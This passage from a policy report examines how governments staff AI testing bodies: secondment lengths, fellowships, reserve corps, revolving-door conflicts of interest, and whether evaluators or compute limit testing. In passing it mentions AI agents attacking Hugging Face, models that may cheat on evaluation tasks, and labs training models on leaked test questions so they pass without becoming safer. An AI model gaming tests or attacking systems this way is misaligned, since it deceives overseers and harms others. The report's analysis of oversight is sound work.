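The AI Security Institute (AISI) takes secondees into technical work. In August 2025 it asked candidates for research director to join for at least 12 months, however they were employed, and said it might be able to support a secondment. It wanted a cyber researcher for at least 24 months and at least four days a week, according to Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*. In its September 2026 notice for the *Misuse Red Team*, AISI gives no minimum but warns that secondees' benefits may differ from those of direct employees.

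In November 2026, AISI's *Careers* page still mentioned secondments and consulting contracts but listed no vacancies for technical evaluators. AISI may have been between hiring rounds.

Two other American schemes mainly supply policy advisers. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, places fellows in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks, generally for a year or two. TechCongress sends technologists to work for members of Congress and committees, usually for about a year. Philanthropic funding covers the fellows' pay, so hosts don't have to budget for it. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, provided most of Horizon's early funding.

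A TechCongress fellow might help draft the bill that funds CAISI, which could matter more to public testing than one extra engineer. But advising a legislator doesn't reduce the backlog of models to test, so counting these fellows as part of the government's testing workforce would understate the shortage.

**Temporary schemes and what their members do**

| Scheme | Size | Length | Pay | Who pays | Main work |
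|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Tech Force | About 500 by November 2026 | One to two years | $150,000–200,000 | Host agency | Modernising government systems |
| Horizon | Small cohorts | Usually one to two years | Stipend | Philanthropic funders | Policy advice |
| TechCongress | Small cohorts | About a year | Stipend | Philanthropic funders | Policy advice in Congress |
| AISI secondments | No published total | At least 12 months in one notice | By agreement | Home employer, AISI or both | Testing and safety research |
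| Meta-funded UK fellowship | At least five | 12 months | Up to £85,000 reimbursed | Meta, through the Turing | Tools for public services |

### How much testing does a short posting yield?

A 12-month posting gives a government less than 12 months of testing. Suppose an evaluator spends three months getting security clearance and learning the team's tools, and one month handing work over, which leaves eight months for testing. To keep 20 evaluators testing at any time, the government would need 30 posts (20 × 12 ÷ 8).

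With the same losses, a 24-month posting leaves 20 months of testing, so the government would need only 24 posts. The calculation assumes that newcomers do no useful testing in their first three months, then work at full speed, and that a replacement arrives the day someone leaves.

The table also covers a slower case, realistic for some posts, in which clearance and learning take seven months. The Institute for Law & AI reports that Secret clearance typically takes several months, while Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive material can take from six months to over a year.

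**Posts needed to keep 20 evaluators at work (illustration)**

| Length of posting | Clearance and learning | Handover | Months of testing | Posts | New recruits a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3 months | 1 month | 8 | 30 | 30 |
| 24 months | 3 months | 1 month | 20 | 24 | 12 |
| 48 months | 3 months | 1 month | 44 | 22 | 5 or 6 |
| 12 months | 7 months | 1 month | 4 | 60 | 60 |
| 24 months | 7 months | 1 month | 16 | 30 | 15 |

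Lengthening postings from one year to two saves only six posts, worth about $1.2 million a year at CAISI's top advertised salary, but it cuts recruitment from 30 people a year to 12. A public team of 20 that relied on one-year postings would each year need recruits equal in number to almost a third of the 100 or so people who complete MATS training.

Newcomers also need training. If each one takes up a month of an experienced colleague's time, training 30 recruits would occupy two and a half evaluators for a year, and training 12 would occupy one. A team made up entirely of one-year secondees would have hardly anyone qualified to do the training.

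The losses can be smaller, since an engineer from a lab's own evaluation team might be useful within weeks and some tests need no clearance. If a one-year posting lost only one month at the start and one at the end, it would require 24 posts, the same as the two-year posting above. A government could get closer to those smaller losses by starting clearance well before the first day, although candidates with other offers may not wait. LawAI recommends interim clearances, which let people begin while the full check continues, and says agencies use them unevenly.

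Two-year terms look like a sensible default for people who build and run tests, and AISI was right to ask for 24 months from its cyber researcher. One year can be enough for a specialist who joins an existing project, such as a virologist checking whether a model's answers would help someone make a weapon.

### What happened to earlier fellows

No scheme for AI evaluators appears to have published how many people completed their postings, how many stayed in government or how many evaluations they finished. Tech Force can't have such figures yet, because its first members started in spring 2026. The best available evidence comes from older technology fellowships, whose members mostly built websites, databases and other public services.

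The US Digital Corps, a two-year programme for people early in their careers, has the most encouraging record. It launched in 2021 and its first fellows started in 2022, according to Nextgov/FCW's *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (2026). Kuang (2026) reports in *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort* that 71 fellows graduated in 2026 and that 87% of them, about 62 people, were staying in full-time government jobs.

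Few people seem to have dropped out of the programme. LawAI puts the 2024 intake at 70, almost the same as the number who graduated two years later, though the graduates may include some who started earlier. The retention figure comes from the programme's own director and counts only people who finished, but it is still impressive given that almost 20,000 technology workers left the federal government in the same period.

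An evaluation scheme would probably keep fewer people than the Digital Corps. The Digital Corps set out to move its fellows into permanent jobs, while Tech Force doesn't necessarily expect to. Digital Corps fellows in Washington started on $86,000, and a federal promotion may have compared well with their outside offers. An evaluator with two years of experience at CAISI could attract offers from METR and several labs at two or more times the salary.

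The Digital Corps also shows how a fellowship can build up a specialised office. FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks the security of cloud services, needs technical staff who can judge a company's product, which is fairly similar to evaluating an AI model. The head of the agency that runs FedRAMP told Digital Corps graduates that most of the FedRAMP team had some connection with the fellowship.

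The Presidential Management Fellows programme is a less successful precedent. It chose promising people early in their careers and left agencies to hire them. In the ten years before the government closed it in 2025, on average half of the finalists got no federal job. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, and some candidates probably gave up waiting. LawAI thinks Tech Force's structure is closer to this programme than to the Digital Corps. A public body that wants secondees should therefore have the posts and the money ready before it chooses people.

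Interest in public service seems strong. NobleReach, a nonprofit that places young technologists in public service, had 250 applicants for the 20 places in its first cohort, then 1,300 and 3,000 for later ones, according to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent*. Tech Force received over 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. Jennifer Anastasoff, who runs the Tech Talent Project, suggests agencies test whether they could hire an interested candidate within two months. But most of these applicants are probably general software engineers, and the numbers are weak evidence of how many could elicit a dangerous capability from a model.

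Smaller schemes bring in people with more experience. The 2026 class of Presidential Innovation Fellows has 17 technology experts from companies and other organisations, according to GSA, which runs the programme. Even three or four such people with the right background might help CAISI more than a large group of recent graduates.

Nobody has measured how much knowledge leaves with short-term staff. Written reports record a test's results, but rarely which prompts nearly worked or why the team rejected an earlier scoring method. A departing evaluator can pass on some of this during a month's handover if the replacement has already started.

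Permanent contracts don't prevent this loss. Geoffrey Irving joined the British institute in April 2024, and by November 2026 AISI's website listed him as its former chief scientist. He had stayed at most 31 months, not much longer than a two-year secondment. One case proves little, but the realistic alternative to a secondee may be an employee who leaves after three years rather than one who stays for 20.

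### Experts on call

Some proposals would keep experts in their normal jobs and call on them when needed. Mahmood proposes a Tech Force Reserve, whose members could work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving the private sector. They would count as special government employees, a category with lighter conflict-of-interest rules. He suggests that Congress provide $100 million for a Pentagon pilot, to cover pay and security clearances. The pilot would help the Pentagon use AI rather than test frontier models, but CAISI could use the same legal category.

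If a full-time year is 220 working days, matching the work of 20 full-time evaluators would take about 34 reservists, each serving the maximum 130 days. Few lab employees could be away for that long every year. A reserve is better suited to supplying specialists for a few weeks than to staffing a permanent testing team.

The Institute for Law & AI proposes a national AI reserve corps for emergencies. The government would vet and clear its members in advance, train them together regularly, and protect their jobs and pay much as it does for military reservists. It could place the corps in the White House, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security or NIST. The main advantage over hiring experts once a crisis has begun is that members would already have clearance, which is the longest delay.

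A reserve corps would still exclude many AI experts living in America, because only US citizens can get the clearances. Past drug use may exclude or deter others, especially in Silicon Valley. The institute proposes reducing how far back drug use counts, or granting more waivers.

Employers may also refuse to release people when the government needs them most. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the engineers who best understood those agents worked at OpenAI, which needed them to contain the problem. The government would have wanted them too, but it could hardly have relied on them alone to judge their employer's response. Reservists from universities, nonprofits and rival labs would be easier to trust but would take longer to understand an unfamiliar system.

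CAISI would get more out of a reserve if the training exercises were real evaluations. If 100 reservists each gave ten days a year, CAISI would have 1,000 days of work a year, as much as four or five full-time evaluators provide. The reservists would also know CAISI's tools before an emergency, and CAISI would have seen which reservists did good work.

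## Does movement between labs and public testers weaken the tests?

No public evaluator is known to have softened an AI test to help a past or future employer. Studies of other public bodies suggest it could happen, especially when one official decides a case involving a firm that may later hire them. But some of the same research finds that officials who want outside jobs are stricter than their colleagues.

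Researchers call the movement of staff between a public body and the companies it oversees the revolving door. They worry that it leads to regulatory capture, where the body's decisions favour those companies. AISI and CAISI can't block a model, so a lab gains less from a friendly evaluator there than a bank would from a friendly regulator. But a mild report could still help a lab defend a risky launch.

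### How a move could bend a result

An evaluator who hopes to work at a lab may not want to annoy it, and could go easy on it without falsifying anything. AISI's attack on one chatbot took six hours, so a tester who gave up after three could have truthfully reported that the safeguards held. An evaluator could also pick easier tasks or call a worrying transcript ambiguous. All of this would look like ordinary poor elicitation to an outsider.

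A public tester who has worked at a lab may trust former colleagues too readily, or share the lab's view of which risks matter. ProMarket describes a possible example of this "cultural capture" at the SEC, the US stock market regulator. A researcher looked for SEC enforcement lawyers who had represented shareholders suing companies and found only five among the 2019 staff. None of the 2015 staff had left for that kind of work. Lawyers who rarely meet lawyers from the shareholders' side may come to see cases as company lawyers do, even if no one offers them a job.

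Shares create a more direct conflict of interest. If a tester keeps $1 million in shares from a former job at a lab, a bad test report that cuts their value by 5% loses the tester $50,000. Some people give up their shares when they leave. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned about the pressure to race, gave up his equity to go, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. But a government can't count on recruits to do this without being asked.

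Staff can also carry confidential knowledge between employers. An engineer on loan from one lab might learn how a rival's unreleased model works and then return to their own lab. An evaluator who joins a lab may know the government's private test questions, and the lab could train its model to refuse those exact questions without making it any safer. Replacing a leaked test takes time. CAISI's DualChem benchmark, for example, took 20 months to appear.

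The prospect of outside jobs may also make officials tougher. Zheng's *The revolving door* describes a "human-capital" theory in which officials are strict because they want to show prospective employers how good they are. This seems plausible for red-teamers, because a lab hiring someone to attack its own models would presumably prefer the tester who had broken them. People from labs also know where safeguards tend to fail, which is why governments want them.

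### Patent examiners and SEC lawyers

The best evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) examined decisions on over a million applications and found that examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the law firms that later hired them.

Patent examiners were still more generous to their future employers when the researchers compared one examiner's decisions on different firms. The office also assigns applications almost at random within each specialist unit. Both facts make it less likely that examiners simply joined the firms with the best applications. Examiners were also 6.2% to 11% more generous to other firms in the same ZIP code as their future employer, where they might have looked for work too. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Patents granted to a future employer later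 received 21% to 27% fewer citations, which suggests they were weaker.

Patent examiners, much like AI evaluators, are technical graduates on government pay whose supervisors are too busy to check much of their work. After two years, examiners earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while the firms that hired them paid from about $100,000 to $160,000. An evaluator who moves to a lab could get a much bigger raise, so the temptation may be stronger. But AI evaluations are usually done by a team, and a colleague may notice if someone stops testing early.

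Lawyers at the SEC behaved differently. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) covers 336 lawyers on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% left for private law firms. If they had gone easy on defendants to get those jobs, their cases should have ended in lighter penalties.

SEC lawyers who later joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the agency had been tougher enforcers. Compared with the cases of lawyers who joined firms in the middle of the specialisation scale, the cases of those who joined firms in the top quarter had 28% higher damages. They were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve charges against the chief executive. This fits the idea that lawyers were showing off their skill.

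On some measures, though, lawyers were more lenient if they worked in Washington or later joined firms with many former SEC staff. The study also covers only cases in which the SEC filed charges, so it would miss a lawyer who quietly dropped an investigation. In AI testing, the equivalent would be an evaluator who never tested for a danger that the lab would rather not discuss.

deHaan and colleagues also looked at lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms, using a smaller sample of 195 lawyer-cases. Their results were no different from anyone else's. This is the most direct evidence here about loyalty to a former employer, and it is mildly reassuring, though a sample that small could miss a modest effect.

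The two studies probably disagree because the employers wanted different things. A firm that fights the SEC wants a formidable lawyer, and it usually wasn't the defendant in that lawyer's cases. A patent firm, by contrast, had its own applications before the examiner. A lab is in both positions because it is the company being tested and also hires people for their skill at finding faults. An evaluator's incentives therefore probably depend on the job. Red-teamers have good reason to impress a lab, while evaluators who write the overall verdict and AI Office staff who decide whether to pursue a breach have more reason to please it.

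### Banks and financial firms

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses about 35,000 online CVs of people who had worked for US banking regulators. More of them moved to the private sector when enforcement was strict, the opposite of what we would expect if regulators earned industry jobs by being lenient.

Lucca and colleagues suggest that banks were paying for knowledge of the rules, which they call "regulatory schooling". They admit the evidence is "naïve to some extent". It compares agencies and states over time, so it can't show whether a particular regulator did a particular bank a favour. Schooling could also give regulators a reason to make rules so complicated that banks have to hire someone who understands them. An evaluator could similarly benefit from a test that nobody else can run.

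*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) examines financial firms that hired former regulators as executives between 2001 and 2015. Share prices rose by an average of 0.6% relative to the industry on the day a hire was announced. Investors may have expected favours, but the firms also became less risky. In the next quarter, the part of share-price volatility specific to each firm fell by about 7.5% of its average level.

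Shive and Forster found little evidence that firms faced fewer enforcement actions or lower fines in the two years before and after a hire. They could see only public enforcement, so they concluded that any favours firms received were "not flagrant". A lab might likewise hire a former tester because it wants to fix its safety problems. The comparison is loose, though, because the hires studied were top executives, and a calmer share price is weak evidence of whether a lab reports a dangerous capability.

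Other evidence is just as mixed. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang found that regulators who move between government and industry issue more enforcement actions than those who don't. But Tabakovic and Wollmann, reviewing earlier research, report that credit-rating analysts gave slightly higher ratings to firms they later joined. One study found that these analysts were also more accurate overall. A public body that recruits experts with lab connections could therefore get better results but still get biased ones about particular labs.

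Former officials can also influence their old colleagues. The SEC sends companies comment letters when it has questions about their filings. *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (2023), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, found that companies that used former SEC lawyers had about 32% lower odds of amending their filings afterwards. If half of other companies amended their filings, about 40% of the companies with former SEC lawyers would. Lawyers who had left the SEC recently accounted for the result, which suggests that personal contacts were the reason. Former AI Office staff might be similarly useful to a lab facing a fine, but former CAISI staff would have less to ask of their old colleagues.

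**Which explanation each main study supports**

| Study | Main finding | Explanation it supports | Similarity to AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabakovic and Wollmann | 12.6–17.6% more patents for future employers | Leniency in hope of a job | High: technical staff judge firms that may hire them |
| deHaan and colleagues | Tougher cases from lawyers who joined specialist firms | Showing skill by being strict | Fairly high for red-teamers |
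| Lucca and colleagues | More exits when enforcement was strict | Knowledge of the rules | Low: no data on individual decisions |
| Shive and Forster | Lower risk at firms after a hire | Expertise | Low: senior executives at financial firms |

Researchers can't yet repeat the patent study for AI evaluators because CAISI has completed only a little over 40 evaluations. If people who later joined labs worked on half of them, and evaluators normally find a serious problem half the time, a gap of less than about 31 percentage points between the two halves could be due to chance. A bias as large as the one at the patent office would be too small to detect, so the lack of proven cases in AI testing is weak evidence that moves to labs don't bias the tests.

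### People who moved from labs to public testing

Several leaders of the AI Security Institute (AISI) came from companies it tests. Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team, and AISI says that Geoffrey Irving and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford between them. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

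Despite these connections, AISI found the vulnerabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic list in their safety documents. But those lists can't show what AISI chose not to test, and the labs decided what to publish.

Leaders have more influence than other staff because they choose what everyone else works on. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, considered the evidence on ordinary SEC staff inconclusive and turned to the agency's division heads, whose backgrounds could affect its whole outlook. The equivalent risk at AISI would be that leaders hired from the labs set a research agenda that matches the labs' own and misses the same problems.

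AISI also has an institutional reason to be gentle with labs, because they give it access to unreleased models voluntarily. Even a manager who had never worked at a lab might hesitate to publish something that could end that access. A legal right to test models would help with this problem, which employment rules don't address.

Paul Christiano's role at CAISI included designing and running tests of frontier models, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*. He had left OpenAI in 2021. He had also been a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, until he stepped down in April 2024 to join the government.

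The public argument over Christiano was mostly about his views. VentureBeat reported in March 2024 that some NIST staff had threatened to resign over his expected appointment because of his ties to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI catastrophe. His critics thought he would take some dangers too seriously, which is the opposite of going easy on labs. No published evaluation shows a bias in either direction.

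Collin Burns, who led CAISI for four days in April 2026, had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), a Commerce Department official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic.

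He can hardly have influenced a test in so short a time. If the concern was bias towards Anthropic, or against its rivals, the government could have kept him away from decisions about specific companies, though that would have been awkward for a director. Removing everyone with a recent lab job would remove many of the people best able to do the work.

### People who moved from government to labs

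Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of what became CAISI, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic to run its work on socially beneficial uses of AI. This sort of move worries critics because her agency had tested Anthropic's models. Yet the agency's published test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released three months before she left, included an unfavourable result for Anthropic, since publicly known attacks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases.

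Rishi Sunak, who created the British institute, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. The committee that then advised on former ministers' jobs told him not to lobby the government for two years after leaving office, and he said he would give the pay to charity. Sunak never tested models himself, so his case is about access to ministers, although it may lead people to question AISI's independence.

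Both examples are famous people, but ordinary evaluators decide how long to keep attacking a model. Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to publish how many of these evaluators leave for labs.

### Who pays for fellows

Outside funders can create conflicts of interest even when nobody has worked at a lab. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny, a White House technology adviser in 2021 and 2022, used a little-known law to hire staff who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny and the staff had ties to a nonprofit whose funder was also a major investor in Anthropic, and some critics called this a conflict of interest.

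Politico raised a similar complaint in 2023 about the Horizon fellows described earlier. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor to Horizon's early funder Open Philanthropy, had invested in Anthropic. Critics said the fellows were pushing Washington to focus on distant AI risks and to favour rules that would suit the leading labs.

A fellow's advice could affect the value of a funder's shares only through many steps. Many people worried about AI before Anthropic existed, and they would probably have supported much the same policies without it. Both disputes also concern policy advice, and neither involves a claim that anyone changed a test result. Still, a funder with shares in a lab is a poor choice to pay someone who tests that lab's models. Several funders could pool their money, or the agency could pay the salary itself.

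### What the current rules require

CAISI evaluators have to disclose their finances to ethics officials, but the public can't see the reports. The notice for a frontier assessment job at CAISI requires a report within 30 days of starting and another every year. The form, OGE-450, covers investments, outside positions and arrangements with former employers, such as a promise of a job to return to.

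Disclosure mainly helps officials decide when someone should step aside from a matter (recusal). US law makes it a crime for federal employees to work on a specific matter that affects their own financial interests or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job. They should also normally avoid matters involving a former employer for a year after leaving, unless an ethics official allows it. An engineer who leaves Anthropic for a two-year government term could therefore be unable to test Anthropic's models for half of that term.

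The engineer also knows most about how those models work during that year. An ethics official could reasonably let the engineer suggest attacks but leave the conclusions to a colleague.

**Main conflict-of-interest rules for public testers**

| Rule | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Confidential report on starting and every year | Staff declare relevant shares and business interests to the department | Candidates and staff declare interests that could affect their independence |
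| Recusal | Own financial interests; usually former employers for a year | Department decides how to manage each conflict | Commission can take an official off a matter |
| After leaving | Permanent ban on representing others to the government on specific matters they handled; one-year limit on senior officials' contacts with their agency | Approval needed for some outside jobs, for up to two years at senior grades and usually one below | Staff report new jobs for two years; Commission can forbid or restrict those that conflict with recent work |

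American cooling-off periods, the times after public service when the law bars certain jobs or contacts, are less restrictive than people often think. Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement at the SEC, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis. He couldn't personally appear before the SEC for the firm's clients for a year, but POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* points out that he could still advise colleagues behind the scenes. The one-year limit applies to senior officials, so an ordinary CAISI evaluator can join a lab immediately after leaving.

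Shares are harder to deal with than contacts. The government can ask a recruit to sell them, and federal employees who must sell can often postpone the capital gains tax by reinvesting in broad funds or government bonds. But someone with shares in a private lab may have to wait to sell them, and until then recusal is the only real protection. Selling vested shares also doesn't remove the conflict if the employee still has unvested ones.

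### What a cooling-off period would cost

Some critics want a stricter rule that would temporarily bar former evaluators from any job at a lab. Suppose an evaluator with a $600,000 lab offer had to spend a year elsewhere on $180,000 first. The delay would cost them $420,000. Spread over two years of public service, that is $210,000 a year, more than CAISI's top advertised salary of $197,200.

**Yearly cost of a ban on lab jobs, spread over time in public service**

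| Length of ban | Total cost | One year served | Two years served | Four years served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | $210,000 | $210,000 | $105,000 | $52,500 |
| One year | $420,000 | $420,000 | $210,000 | $105,000 |
| Two years | $840,000 | $840,000 | $420,000 | $210,000 |

To make up for a one-year ban, CAISI would have to pay a two-year recruit about $407,000 a year, roughly twice the pay ceiling. The extra pay needed per year is lower for people who stay longer, so the ban would most harm the short appointments that governments use to attract lab engineers.

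Taxes would reduce the loss to roughly $110,000 a year for a single person in California, compared with take-home pay of about $130,000 at CAISI's top salary. Even so, few engineers would accept a job on those terms.

A narrower ban would cost the evaluator less. If the evaluator could spend the year working at METR for $394,500, the middle of its pay range for evaluation work, the loss would fall to $205,500, or about $103,000 for each year of service. But METR can't hire everyone who leaves a public body, and it works closely with the labs.

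The government could also pay people during the ban, as some banks do when traders leave. Under the earlier assumptions, 12 of 20 evaluators on two-year postings would leave each year. Paying each of them CAISI's top salary for another year would cost about $2.4 million, or 24% of the agency's $10 million appropriation. Each person who left would still be about $223,000 worse off if they also earned $180,000 elsewhere, or $403,000 if they didn't work.

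A ban on such moves that was long enough to matter would affect many people. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) describes a study of 6,430 directors and executives at America's largest listed companies. The study found that 495 had come from government, and over a third of those had moved within two years. They were much more senior than most evaluators, who would probably move faster.

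Researchers who disagree about the effects of the revolving door are all cautious about restricting it. Chicago Booth Review's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports Lucca and his co-authors' warning that restrictions could make it harder for regulators to recruit. Tabakovic and Wollmann, who found the clearest bias, also warn that a cooling-off period could discourage talented people from becoming examiners. A general ban on ordinary evaluators taking lab jobs seems likely to do more harm than good. A ban is easier to defend for the few officials who decide on fines or licences.

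### Protecting independence at lower cost

A public body can reduce the room for leniency by fixing the test plan in advance, including how many hours to spend on elicitation, how many times to run each task and what counts as a serious result. Evaluators could still depart from the plan, but they would have to record why. Someone who stopped after three hours of a planned six, for example, would have to explain the decision to a colleague.

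The people who score transcripts often don't need to know which lab made the model. Removing names won't always hide the lab's identity, because models have recognisable habits, but it takes almost no effort. Managers can also move evaluators onto another company's models as soon as they begin job talks with a lab. This is a small inconvenience for a three-month job search, as long as there are other models to test.

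Rerunning tests would catch mistakes as well as favouritism. Suppose CAISI had 20 evaluators and a separate team repeated one in ten of their tests. If a rerun took as much work as the original, the team would need two people, who would together cost $394,400 a year at the top salary. A single departing evaluator would lose more than that from a one-year ban. The second team would need to choose which tests to repeat, because otherwise evaluators could work carefully only on the tests they expected to be checked.

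Publishing methods lets outsiders do some of this checking for free. A body can release its scoring rules, number of runs and time spent on elicitation while keeping dangerous details and reusable questions private. CAISI lost much of this protection in June 2026, when the administration stopped it from publishing assessments. A departing evaluator has less to take to a lab if only a few people can see the full set of private questions and evaluators regularly replace some of them.

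The clearinghouse proposed by the Federation of American Scientists would help with private auditors, who depend on their clients for work, but it wouldn't stop an individual evaluator from hoping for a job at a lab. Patent examiners received patent applications almost at random and still favoured the firms that later hired them.

Governments could also publish where their evaluators go to work after leaving. Former SEC staff must give notice when they intend to represent a company before the agency, and Chicago Booth Review's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door?* cites a count of 789 such notices over five years. A similar register for AI testing could list each leaver's new employer and the labs whose models they had tested in their last year. It would cost very little, and after a few years researchers could compare the leavers' tests with other evaluators' work on the same models.

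## Is expert labour scarcer than compute?

For most tests, skilled evaluators are scarcer than compute, the computing power used to run and test models. Compute becomes the scarcer resource when a body with a small budget, such as CAISI, tests AI agents on long tasks. A public body could fill every evaluator post and still run short of compute. Adding staff or compute helps little when a lab withholds a model or the evidence about it.

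### What "scarcer" means

The scarcer input is the one where a little more money or time would increase credible testing the most. Economists call it the binding constraint, because more of anything else wouldn't increase output. It can differ between organisations. Evaluators may be rare worldwide, but an agency whose 30 evaluators have used up their compute budget by June needs more compute.

Compute is expensive, but an agency with a contract can often buy more the same day. An evaluator may cost less than the runs they supervise and still take six months to hire and clear. Even with spare money, an agency may be unable to add evaluators within one budget year, though it could train some over five years.

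Evaluators can have to wait for compute too. Labs or their cloud partners control the servers that run closed models, and a lab can limit how many requests a tester sends. A government's own supercomputer can run open-weight models, but it can run a closed model only if the lab hands it over.

Evaluations also have to be credible. If a task has a faulty scoring rule, running it ten thousand times makes the result more precise but doesn't correct the error.

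### One evaluation, stage by stage

METR's best-known test measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model would have a 50% chance of completing. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. A simple curve of this kind is P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where P is the chance of success, t is how long a skilled person needs, h is the time horizon and b sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model would complete an eight-hour task 20% of the time.

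The first step in an evaluation, deciding which danger to test for, takes expert time but no compute. METR chose to measure whether AI systems can do long tasks on their own, while AISI's biologists might ask whether a chatbot could help someone make anthrax.

Engineers then build the tasks, including the environment the model works in and a program that scores the result. METR's suite grew from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). AI agents could in principle do some of this work, but OpenAI's agents succeeded in only 29% of their attempts to build training and evaluation environments, as iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports.

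To calculate a time horizon, METR also needs human baselines, which measure how skilled people perform on the same tasks. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the model and asks them to work as fast as they can. It then averages the successful times using the geometric mean. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, says METR pays them at least $50 an hour.

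METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff evaluate a new model. They first set up access and learn how the model behaves, which takes longer for unreleased models because of the security controls. They then elicit its abilities on a small practice set of tasks, choosing the software that gives the model tools and fixing failures unrelated to ability. They launch the main runs, six per task, only after these steps.

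These come to about 1,000 runs, which should take about a day. That total fits six attempts at each of the old suite's 170 tasks (1,020 runs), while the 228-task suite would need 1,368. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) gave eight attempts per task as typical, or about 1,800 runs on the larger suite. Extra runs use more compute, but they also produce more transcripts to check.

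METR often has to restart runs because the software breaks or a task needs fixing. AI models and keyword searches then flag runs in which the model may have cheated, staff flag others by hand, and several human reviewers check all the flagged runs. The process takes at least one to two weeks, so a day of runs accounts for at most 7% to 14% of the time. This excludes the months METR had already spent on tasks and baselines.

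**The stages of an evaluation and what they use**

| Stage | Main input | Published cost or time |
|---|---|---|
| Threat definition | People | None |
| Task building | People, some compute for trials | 20 months from announcement to first result for DualChem |
| Human baselines | People outside the team | At least $50 an hour (Lee) |
| Elicitation | People, some compute | About six hours for AISI's attack on one chatbot |
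| Runs | Compute | About a day for 1,000 runs, in theory (METR) |
| Reading transcripts | People, helped by AI models | Part of METR's one to two weeks |
| Interpretation | People | Part of METR's one to two weeks |
| Reporting | People | None |

Seven of the eight stages depend mainly on people, but that doesn't settle which input is scarcer, because one stage can cost more than the other seven combined. At an average of $150 a run, 1,000 runs would cost $150,000, less than the top advertised annual salary for a CAISI evaluator. But METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run trying to speed up the training of a small language model, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. At that maximum, 15 runs would cost the same $150,000.

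### An example with two inputs

Suppose a public body has 30 evaluators and $5 million a year for compute, and each evaluation needs 1.5 years of one person's work and $150,000 of compute. All four numbers are assumptions, chosen to show how the answer changes.

The evaluators have time for 20 evaluations (30 ÷ 1.5), and the compute budget would pay for 33 ($5 million ÷ $150,000). Labour is the binding constraint, so the body completes 20 and has $2 million of its compute budget left over. Another $1 million of compute would add no evaluations, while three more evaluators would add two.

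Now suppose the tests involve longer tasks and each evaluation needs $500,000 of compute. The same budget pays for only ten, and half the evaluators' time goes unused. Another $1 million of compute would then add two evaluations, and three more evaluators would add none.

**Evaluations a year with 30 evaluators and $5 million of compute (illustration)**

| Compute per evaluation | Evaluators allow | Compute allows | Completed | Binding constraint |
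|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 20 | 33 | 20 | Labour |
| $250,000 | 20 | 20 | 20 | Both |
| $500,000 | 20 | 10 | 10 | Compute |

Compute becomes scarcer than evaluators when each evaluation needs more than $250,000 of compute. A body with more evaluators and the same compute budget would reach that point at a lower amount per evaluation. With 60 evaluators, the threshold would be $125,000.

A body that could move money freely between staff and compute would do better in both cases. If each evaluator costs $300,000 a year including pension and overheads, the total budget is $14 million. With compute at $150,000 per evaluation, the body should employ 35 people and could complete about 23 evaluations. At $500,000, it should employ 22 people, spend $7.4 million on compute and complete between 14 and 15 evaluations, nearly 50% more than with the fixed budget. But moving money from compute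 to staff requires a recruitment campaign, not just a decision, which is a reason to treat labour as scarcer when the two are nearly in balance.

The example also assumes that people and compute can't replace each other, which is too strict. A skilled evaluator may find in ten attempts what a crude automated search finds in 10,000. Conversely, a tester with plenty of compute can let a model try many approaches instead of carefully designing one.

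### The case for labour

Beth Barnes of METR and Michael Kratsios of the White House both say the problem is a shortage of people, but Barnes runs an organisation that is hiring, and Kratsios was discussing a request for more resources. METR's tasks are better evidence than either statement.

Most of the tasks behind METR's original time horizons took human contractors eight hours or less, according to its February 2026 progress report. The larger January 2026 suite had 31 tasks of at least eight hours, up from 14, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

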